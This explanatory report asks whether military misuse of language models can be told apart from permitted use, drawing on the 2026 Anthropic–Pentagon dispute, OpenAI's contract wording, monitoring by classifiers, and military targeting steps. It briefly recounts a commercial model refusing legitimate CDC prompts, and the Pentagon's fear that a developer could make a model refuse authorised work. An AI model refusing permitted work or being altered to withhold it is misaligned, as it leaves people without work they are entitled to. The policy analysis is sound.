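# Whether forbidden military uses of language models can be told apart from permitted ones

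## The limits, the deployments and what a developer can see

Armed forces use large language models, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that read and write text. The companies that sell these models set *usage limits*, which are rules, in a contract or in the developer's own policy, that forbid a customer some uses of a model. Two such limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, set off a public fight in early 2026 between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fight was mostly about who may set the limits, and much less about how anyone would find out that a customer had broken one.

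### What the models do in defence work

Much of the work is reading and summarising. According to Scientific American, Claude condensed information for the Pentagon but could not pull a trigger. This work can still be closely tied to combat. During the American campaign in Iran, Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that uses classified data to find and rank targets in real time, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by McNamee. The tasks included sorting satellite images and drone footage, helping to identify possible targets, and supporting research and intelligence-gathering, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a summary of BBC reporting published on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

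Ordinary office work is at the other end. The Pentagon runs an unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, where staff can chat with commercial models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one official there refuses to look at any work that has not gone through AI at least once. Another complained that staff can't use the platform to build agents, which are set-ups where a model carries out a series of actions with little supervision, and that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home.

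### The limits, and the Pentagon's objection

Anthropic never held its military customers to the full list of rules that bind the public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of the case. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person deciding.

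Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits in emails to the Pentagon as judgements about the product. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that the consequences of a mistake were too serious. On surveillance, he argued that legislators wrote the existing law before AI changed what a government can do with data about its citizens, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

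OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

The Pentagon instead wanted contracts to allow *all lawful purposes*, meaning that the customer may use a model for anything the law permits and the developer adds no prohibitions of its own. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to include such wording in every contract for AI services.

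There is a serious case for this position, despite the insults that later accompanied it. Elected officials and the commanders under them, not software companies, answer for military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But AFPI argues that the company cannot expect to embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon also had a practical worry, because Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings until shortly before the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier.

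Officials also complained about vagueness. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official argued that there was a considerable grey area around both categories, and that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Of all the Pentagon's objections, the one about vagueness bears most directly on detection, because nobody can write a program to sort uses if the two parties to a contract cannot agree in advance which ones fall under a limit.

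### The 2026 dispute

Talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil had begun in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and kept the two. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it.

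Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced the designation that same afternoon and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March. A day later Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and writing that the two sides were "very close".

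OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and also states limits. On 2 March the company published stronger wording on domestic surveillance. OpenAI said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic.

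Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) distinguishes. In a federal district court in California, the company challenged the use of section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a procurement power specific to the military. In the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, it challenged the use of section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

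Anthropic won the California case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, had denied it due process, and had misused section 3252. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin's order permanently blocks the measures, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

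Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on the other statute. It found by two votes to one on 25 September that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform work the Pentagon considered authorised, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

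The section 3252 designation is therefore void, but the section 4713 designation stands. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had emerged by early December.

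Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported, with users there now trying ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October officials confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with a BBC report, relayed by 吳, in which several people said Claude was still helping with operations against Iran at the start of October. Outsiders had to decide whose account to trust even to know whether the military was using a particular model in a particular month.

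### Who holds the record

An assessor needs a *record*, meaning anything kept about a model's use, to check whether a customer has kept to a limit. A full record would include users' prompts, the model's outputs, the times, the accounts, and the tool calls (requests the model sends to other software, such as a database search). Who holds the record depends on where the model runs.

In a **developer-run cloud**, the model runs on computers the developer controls. All prompts and outputs pass through those computers, so the developer can read and store them, though it may have promised not to. Many business customers buy *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of prompts or outputs. A program can still inspect each message as it passes, but if someone later notices a suspicious pattern, the developer cannot go back and read earlier messages.

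In a **contractor-run classified network**, the developer hands over a copy of the model and a contractor or the military runs it. This is how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic supplied a version called Claude Gov, and users reached it through partner companies' platforms. Any records belong to whoever runs the network, and the developer's staff can see them only if the operator chooses to share them and the staff hold the right security clearances.

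An **isolated network** has no connection to the outside. It might be a set of machines in a secure building, or a computer on a ship or in a vehicle (an "edge" device). The operator decides whether to keep a record, and no data leaves unless a person physically carries it out. A developer whose model runs there learns only what the operator tells it.

Vincent notes that the Pentagon's suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary from one workspace to the next. The developer's chance of noticing a breach can therefore differ considerably between two users in the same department, even when the same usage limit applies to both.

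### "No visibility" and "independently verify"

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in the spring that once the Pentagon has deployed one of its models, the company cannot see how the model is used, has no technical ability to control it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California support this. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

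According to the order, Claude Gov contains a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but cannot intervene in anything the model does. The scores were therefore accumulating on the government's side as a rough index of suspect prompts, and Anthropic, whose limits were at stake, had no access to them.

A developer that cannot see how its model is used has to rely on asking. An Anthropic executive once asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's part in a military operation. It is unclear from the court papers whether the concern was legal, moral or technical, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Michael still listed the episode among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk.

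In the litigation, Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it might sabotage the military's systems was that it cannot see into them or change them. But by saying this, Anthropic also conceded that it could not have known whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits.

OpenAI makes the opposite claim. Its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, with safety systems that the company operates. OpenAI says this architecture "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It plans to do this with classifiers that it can run and update, which are programs that score how likely a message is to belong to a forbidden kind. It also relies on engineers and safety researchers with security clearances, who work alongside the government. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It adds that other developers have relied mainly on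 usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

OpenAI's confidence rests partly on where its models run. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and it does not put its models on edge devices. An outsider with access to the contract and the network could check where the models run without reading any messages. This would not settle the claim about surveillance, since a cloud model can analyse data about Americans as easily as data about anyone else. For that claim, the company relies on the contract, existing law, and its classifiers and staff.

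It is hard to judge from the announcement whether those measures amount to verification. The announcement gives no figures for how well the classifiers work, no retention period for prompts and outputs, and no account of which messages the cleared staff may read. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the customer and had no more access to OpenAI's figures than other outsiders. Running a classifier over the traffic lets OpenAI inspect it, but OpenAI's claim that it can "verify" also requires that inspection can establish whether a use is forbidden.

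### Measuring whether looking works

A *monitor* is a system that reads a model's traffic and flags suspect use. It may contain classifiers, or a second language model that reads the first one's work. *Recall* is the share of forbidden cases that the monitor flags, so if users make ten forbidden requests and it flags eight, recall is 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted cases that it wrongly flags, so if it flags 20 out of 1,000 permitted requests, the rate is 2%. Both numbers are needed to judge a monitor, because one that flags every message has perfect recall and one that flags nothing has no false positives.

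Military customers know well the problems that mistakes of the second kind cause. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The prompts looked wrong, but the agency had legitimate reasons for them that a member of the public might not have. They were acceptable because of who was asking and why, and the model had no reliable information about either. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

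Many military requests are like that. An analyst pastes in a month of phone locations and asks which devices travel together. This is routine intelligence work if the phones belong to a foreign militia, but it may be what both companies forbid if they belong to people in Ohio. An officer asks for a ranked list of vehicles to strike. The list looks the same whether a commander then studies it for an hour or a launcher automatically fires at the vehicles on it.

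Secrecy and contract terms determine who can see the record of how a model is used, and a government and a developer could agree to change them. If they did, and an assessor had every prompt, output and tool call, along with the time and account for each, could the assessor or any program tell a forbidden use from a permitted one?

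## Deciding what would count as a breach

By late February 2026 the Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, the same two things Anthropic wanted to forbid. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might come down to how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice. Before examining the record, an assessor therefore needs to turn each prohibition into a test that two people could apply to the same case and get the same answer.

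Such a test needs a *deciding fact*, meaning the fact that makes a particular use forbidden. If it alone were different, the use would be permitted. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have published rely on six kinds of deciding fact.

| Deciding fact | A limit that turns on it | Does it normally appear in a prompt or output? |
|---|---|---|
| Content requested | No help with designing a nerve agent | Yes |
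| Whose data is involved | No surveillance of Americans | Partly. Names and addresses often appear, but citizenship and residence status usually don't |
| Purpose | No monitoring of people to punish them for protesting | Rarely, unless the user volunteers it, and the user may lie |
| Scale | No *mass* surveillance | Seldom in one message. Counting many messages may reveal it, though one short prompt can also start a search of millions of files |
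| Legal authority | No monitoring without the court order that the law requires | Rarely. A user may cite an order, but the order itself sits in another system |
| What is done with the answer | No strike without a person's approval | No, because it happens afterwards, unless the model itself acts through a tool call |

An assessor can normally read only the requested content in full. The two limits at the centre of the 2026 dispute depend mostly on the other facts. To identify "mass surveillance of Americans", an assessor needs to know at least whose data the model handled and how many people it covered. Identifying "lethal autonomous warfare" requires knowing what happened after the model answered.

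### One request in four situations

Suppose someone on a Pentagon system asks a language model to "summarise what is known about Peter Novak, including his associates, affiliations and recent travel." The model searches the files it can reach and writes a page. Here are four invented situations in which a user might send that request.

1. Novak is a foreign arms dealer who lives abroad. An analyst with an authorised intelligence task wants to know who his customers are. This is permitted.
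2. Novak is an American from Ohio who has applied for a job that needs a security clearance. He has signed a form agreeing to a background check. This is permitted.
3. Novak is the same man from Ohio. He recently organised a protest outside a military base, and an officer wants material to discredit him. This is forbidden.
4. Novak is again the man from Ohio, but nobody is interested in him in particular. A script is sending the same request for each of 40,000 Americans whose phones were near the protest, according to location data that the military bought. This is forbidden.

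The verdicts come from the developers' own wording. OpenAI's contract allows the handling of private information for "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which covers the arms dealer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for its ordinary customers, exempts analysis that the individual has agreed to, which covers the background check. OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships, a policy document from July 2026, rule out domestic use of its models to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) justified the surveillance limit by his fear that AI would assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The 40,000 requests are close to what he described.

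The background check and the attempt to discredit Novak can involve the same man and the same files, so the two outputs might match word for word, leaving an assessor unable to tell which was which. The arms dealer's case is a little easier because the output would probably mention a foreign address, although people with foreign addresses sometimes hold American passports. The 40,000 requests stand out when someone looks at them together, but a personnel office checking 40,000 recruits would produce the same pattern.

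The limits also give different results for Novak. The officer who wants to discredit him is targeting one person, and Anthropic's limit for the Pentagon covers only *mass* surveillance, so it is doubtful that this would breach it. The Pentagon might also reject the conclusion that this breaches OpenAI's limit. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" to use a model to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political fundraising group that takes some of its money from Anthropic. But if he is right, OpenAI and the Pentagon could agree on every fact about Novak and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the contract.

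### OpenAI's contract, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published excerpts from its contract on 28 February and 2 March 2026. The weapons clause forbids using the model to "independently direct" an autonomous weapon wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Whether the model independently directed a weapon depends on how its output was used, so the assessor must find out whether the output went to the weapon directly or through a person. Someone must also establish whether any rule required human control of that weapon on that mission. If no rule did, the clause forbids nothing. A companion clause on other high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way, covering only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a person.

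The February wording on surveillance requires intelligence work to comply with a list of laws and directives. It also bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A *U.S. person* is, roughly, a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or an American organisation, so the assessor needs to know whose data the model read. The clause sets no numerical limit, though "unconstrained" suggests one. On a literal reading, monitoring is constrained as long as some legal rule governs it, however many people it covers, so whether there is a breach again depends on legal authority. The same is true of the clause on domestic law enforcement, which permits anything allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, the statute that restricts the use of soldiers as police.

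The March addition is stricter. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, which rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. The earlier text named only "private information", which would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data outside the limit, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out. The new wording makes a breach easier to assess in one way, because it no longer matters whether the military bought the data.

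"Intentionally" and "deliberate" make a breach harder to identify because they depend on the government's purpose. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, argued that the two words could leave the clause with little effect. The government generally treats its collection of Americans' data as incidental to a search for something else. U.S. Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans without, arguably, "deliberately" tracking any of them. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card right there".

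There is still a good reason for the contract to refer to intent. Foreign and American data travel through the same cables and sit in the same commercial datasets, and an analyst often can't tell them apart before looking. Without that reference, an analyst who searched for ships' crews in a foreign port and found one American sailor would have broken the contract. However, the clause has no middle category for collection that is unintended but entirely predictable, such as the prayer-app purchase.

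The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. Laperruque reported that the government has long applied it only to collecting data, and not to searching data it already holds. On that usage, none of the four Novak requests is surveillance, because in each the model only reads files the government already has. *All Lawful Use*, a long guest post on the contract by anonymous contributors to Astral Codex Ten, describes nearly the reverse: officials call building a database "gathering", and reserve "mass domestic surveillance" for searching it in bulk. The two accounts may describe different officials or different statutes. Either way, an assessor needs a definition that both parties have signed. OpenAI and the Pentagon may not have one. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national-security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

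### Limits that move with the law

Because many of these phrases depend on legal authority, critics object that the limits will change whenever the law or the Pentagon's policy does. The objection is strongest for autonomous weapons because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the main constraint on them is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite whenever it likes.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. This would help an assessor, who could judge every case against the texts in force in early 2026.

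It isn't clear that the published wording achieves this. Astral Codex Ten points out that the opening permission, for all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law", has no date, and that only one of the instruments in the excerpt has a date stamp. The years attached to the statutes are part of their names. It also reports Carson's view that a reference to a law normally means the latest version unless the contract expressly says otherwise. It concedes that a specific clause tends to prevail over a general one, which helps OpenAI, and that unpublished parts of the contract could settle the question.

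The one date stamp is on the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which is cited in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. The phrase about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, so, judging by the published text, OpenAI's argument is weakest for the words that matter most to a weapons assessor.

Fixing the text would still leave its interpretation to officials. Laperruque noted that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data without a warrant. He also recalled the 2001 Justice Department memos that approved dragnet surveillance, which the government later withdrew. For years those memos were in effect the law for the officials who relied on them. An assessor trying to establish legal authority may therefore find that the prompt lacks the necessary fact and that the rule that would decide the case is secret.

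### OpenAI's Principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced the Principles on 8 July and applied them to the company's existing Pentagon work. The Principles don't separate offensive from defensive uses. OpenAI reasons that the same operation may count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

Michael had made a similar point to Amodei in January, in emails that The Next Web (2026) described. He wrote that the Pentagon recognised no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable". He and OpenAI are surely right on this narrow point. A request to find the gaps in a radar network could come from its operators or from someone planning to fly past it, and an assessor who saw only the request could not tell which.

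The Principles also do not forbid targeting as such. Systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny", in which reviewers consider the system's role, how close it comes to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. A person need not approve every action, but people must make informed decisions about the types of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. Their judgement must also be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", which excludes a reviewer who defers to the machine or has no time to check it. Whether a use meets these conditions depends on what people do with the model's answer, including how carefully somebody thought before approving it, which is particularly hard to establish.

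OpenAI considers the Principles consistent with the restrictions it announced in February, but applying the two can lead to different conclusions about the same case. One example is a model-directed group of drones that picks its own targets within an area and period that an officer has chosen.

- The February announcement lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without qualification. This would forbid the drones.
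- The contract would forbid them only if a law, regulation or policy required closer human control.
- The Principles might permit them, if the officer's choices were informed and the level of authorisation was appropriate.

The contract presumably governs in a legal dispute, but an assessor working from the announcement would report a breach where one working from the contract would not.

On surveillance, the Principles are in some ways broader than the contract. They protect anyone within a government's jurisdiction, including a foreign student in Ohio, whereas the contract's March wording protects "U.S. persons and nationals". They also forbid inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. An assessor could see the inference in an output that identified someone as, say, a Muslim or a trade unionist, but the disadvantage would happen somewhere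 else, perhaps months later. The Principles don't specify how many people must be affected before surveillance counts as "mass".

OpenAI expects documented decisions to fill the gaps over time, and compares them to case law. This is a sensible way to make a vague standard usable, and courts have long clarified words such as "reasonable" in the same way. However, OpenAI plans to share the precedents within the company, and an outside assessor would need to read them to apply them.

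### Anthropic's rules and its exceptions

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms. Much of the policy depends on the content requested. Customers may not use Claude to develop software for targeting, fire control or engagement, whoever they are and whatever their reasons. They also may not track a person without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". This wording covers searching data as well as collecting it, so it avoids the gap between the two that Laperruque found in OpenAI's contract. The policy lists battlefield management as a forbidden form of tracking.

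Even this policy depends partly on purpose, since its ban on compiling a dossier on someone applies when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm that person. Still, someone reading the record could apply much of the policy without further investigation.

A military customer could hardly work under Anthropic's standard usage policy, so the policy lets the company write different terms for certain governments. These terms may fit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the contract and the safeguards adequate to limit the harm. Anthropic described an early set of these exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post announcing that two Claude 3 models were available to the U.S. intelligence community. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to combat human trafficking,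 uncover sabotage campaigns or warn of military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations.

These exceptions make the limits harder to check. Under the public policy, an assessor can tell from the request alone that mapping a stranger's contacts is a likely breach. Under the government exception, the same request is allowed if the stranger is foreign and the task has legal authority, and the assessor usually can't see either fact. The exception also covers the customers whose misuse would matter most. A single word, such as "unauthorized", can make a limit hard to check in the same way. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays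 a report that contrasted Anthropic's broad ban with OpenAI's usage policy of the time, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so might have left legal monitoring open.

Anthropic kept two limits for the Pentagon, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance, and neither depends on legal authority. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. He opposed mass domestic surveillance even where it is legal. An assessor would therefore not need access to secret legal opinions, and a change in Pentagon policy would not change the limits. The assessor would still need to know how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", and whether a person who spends a few seconds on each target counts as being in the loop.

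### Purpose or observable features

A drafter who wanted limits that an assessor could enforce would have to decide how much those limits should depend on the user's purpose. The argument for relying on purpose is that it usually determines whether a use is wrong. A vetting officer can use the page about Novak harmlessly, but the same page is dangerous if someone who wants to silence him has it. A rule based only on the page would have to treat both cases alike.

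Courts also decide questions of purpose. In the Anthropic litigation, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to determine whether the Pentagon had acted from fear of sabotage or to punish a critic. Lin relied on the government's "contemporaneous words and deeds". These included Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and Michael's continued negotiating after the designation. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, in sensitive settings. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear that the company was a saboteur.

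Anthropic also alleged a retaliatory pretext in its D.C. Circuit petition, which the court denied, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The two rulings involved different statutes, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but they do suggest that capable people can examine the same events and disagree about motive. Lin also had emails, public statements and sworn declarations, while someone reading a model's traffic has almost no such evidence. The courts' example supports purpose-based limits only where the assessor can demand evidence beyond the traffic itself.

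The rules could instead forbid things that anyone with access can observe. Two assessors would then usually agree on whether a rule had been broken, and a program could do some of the checking. The customer would know in advance what was forbidden, which would address the Pentagon's complaint about grey areas. OpenAI's arrangement already contains two such rules, and both show the drawback of this approach.

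OpenAI relies on a cloud-only rule to prevent fully autonomous weapons. But Astral Codex Ten objected that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon over a data link, much as a human pilot flies a drone from far away. A customer could therefore obey the rule and still use the model in a fully autonomous weapon.

The other is the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. An assessor could check this against the list of accounts. Laperruque asked what would stop an excluded agency from having another Pentagon office run its requests, or from using the system through a joint task force. The rule also blocks much work that nobody objects to. Carson told The Intercept that it would keep OpenAI's tools from agencies doing urgent analysis for the war with Iran, which he found so implausible that he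 doubted the provision was in the contract.

Developers can combine the two approaches by using an observable feature to decide when to ask about purpose and authority. The heightened scrutiny in OpenAI's Principles is close to this. Reviewers can recognise a targeting system from its design and ask the customer to explain who approves strikes and under what rules, before the system handles any traffic. Customers may later use the system for something else, so someone would have to keep asking how it is used. The Pentagon may not welcome that, since Michael complained about the Anthropic executive who asked a vendor about one operation.

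## Targeting support and autonomous weapons: what the record shows

A senior administration official told Axios that the Anthropic executive's question concerned the raid of 3 January 2026, in which American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with its own partners beyond routine technical matters. Neither side explained what Claude had done. It may have summarised documents about Maduro's guards or helped to choose which buildings to hit.

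Both tasks could be *targeting support*, which is help with finding, describing, ranking or checking targets, but not deciding to strike them. Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon allowed targeting support, but its public policy largely doesn't. An assessor applying the public policy would therefore have to distinguish targeting support from ordinary analysis, while one applying the Pentagon limits would have to distinguish it from a strike that no person decided on.

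### How the American military picks targets

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) publicly describes the targeting process. Staff prepare most targets in advance and use a faster version of the same steps for targets that turn up during the current day's operations.

Analysts first find something that matters to the enemy, such as a radar, and open an electronic folder on it. They then identify and locate it. A validation board checks it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. If analysts may have misidentified a site, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, but their answer does not limit the commander's authority to attack. Subordinate commands nominate targets, specialists match weapons to them and estimate the harm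 to civilians, and the joint force commander approves a ranked list. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another attack.

A language model could help at every step. The requests below are invented.

| Step | What someone might ask a model | Permitted work that produces the same request |
|---|---|---|
| Find | "List the air-defence radars that have appeared in this district since Monday." | Order-of-battle analysis, which works out what units and equipment an enemy has and where |
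| Identify | "Is the vehicle in these images a missile launcher or a fuel truck?" | Force protection, for a convoy about to use that road |
| Prioritise | "Rank these 40 sites by how much the enemy's air defence depends on them." | Planning a flight route that avoids the worst of them |
| Check for civilian harm and legality | "Which clinics, schools and wells lie within 500 metres of these points?" | Humanitarian planning |
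| Approve | "Put the case for and against striking site 12 on one page." | A staff exercise, or a lawyer's review afterwards |
| Strike | "Put this position and time into the standard message for the aircraft." | A supply drop or a medical evacuation |
| Assess | "Compare these images and describe the damage to the bridge." | Planning repairs, or relief after an earthquake |

Analysis can also become targeting without another message to the model. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regional commands keep databases of possible targets for their contingency plans, and general intelligence studies feed into them. Someone might use a report on a country's radars to plan a strike a year after it was written, even though an assessor would have been right to call the original request analysis.

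Some requests are easier to identify as targeting support. Staff who match weapons to targets need to know how many bombs of a certain type would collapse a particular bunker, and exactly where each should hit. Few people ask that for other reasons, although an engineer designing a bunker might. An assessor who could read a whole session would often recognise targeting support by this stage. But people also do this work before strikes that a commander has considered carefully, so the assessor could not tell from it whether a weapon was autonomous.

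### Maven and the reported operations

The best-documented use of a language model in this process is in the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Palantir became the main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs how the platform works from public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished Palantir documents.

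Maven's computer-vision models, which are separate from the language model, find objects in satellite and drone images and put yellow boxes around them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

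Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Claude supplied the feature that let users question Maven in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models could also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, spot patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. In an example that Palantir published in March, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. These sources show what the software can do, but a vendor's demonstration is weak evidence of how soldiers used it in a war.

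Some claims about the war in Iran come from named officials. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, saying that AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Cooper did not name Claude in that remark.

The accounts of what Claude did come mostly from unnamed people. The Washington Post's report relied on three people familiar with the system, according to the security site OODA Loop. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's account of the report, Maven "powered by" Claude suggested targets, issued precise coordinates, ranked targets by importance and evaluated strikes. This describes Maven and Claude together, so the coordinates may have come from the vision software or a map database rather than from Claude.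 Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, and that Maven was the more important system. There is even less information about Venezuela. Press reports say that forces used Claude through Palantir, and CSIS describes the system involved only as "unspecified".

This suggests that even a complete record of Claude's traffic would cover only part of the process, because the vision software finds many of the targets and a person uses Palantir's screen to select one and order the strike.

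### Directive 3000.09

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens between the model's answer and the attack. The Pentagon's rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A commentary for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left this phrase unchanged. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

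There is a reasonable case for letting the standard vary by weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than a sailor can decide, and the same rule wouldn't suit a drone over a city. But an assessor can't test a case against a standard that the customer adjusts for each weapon.

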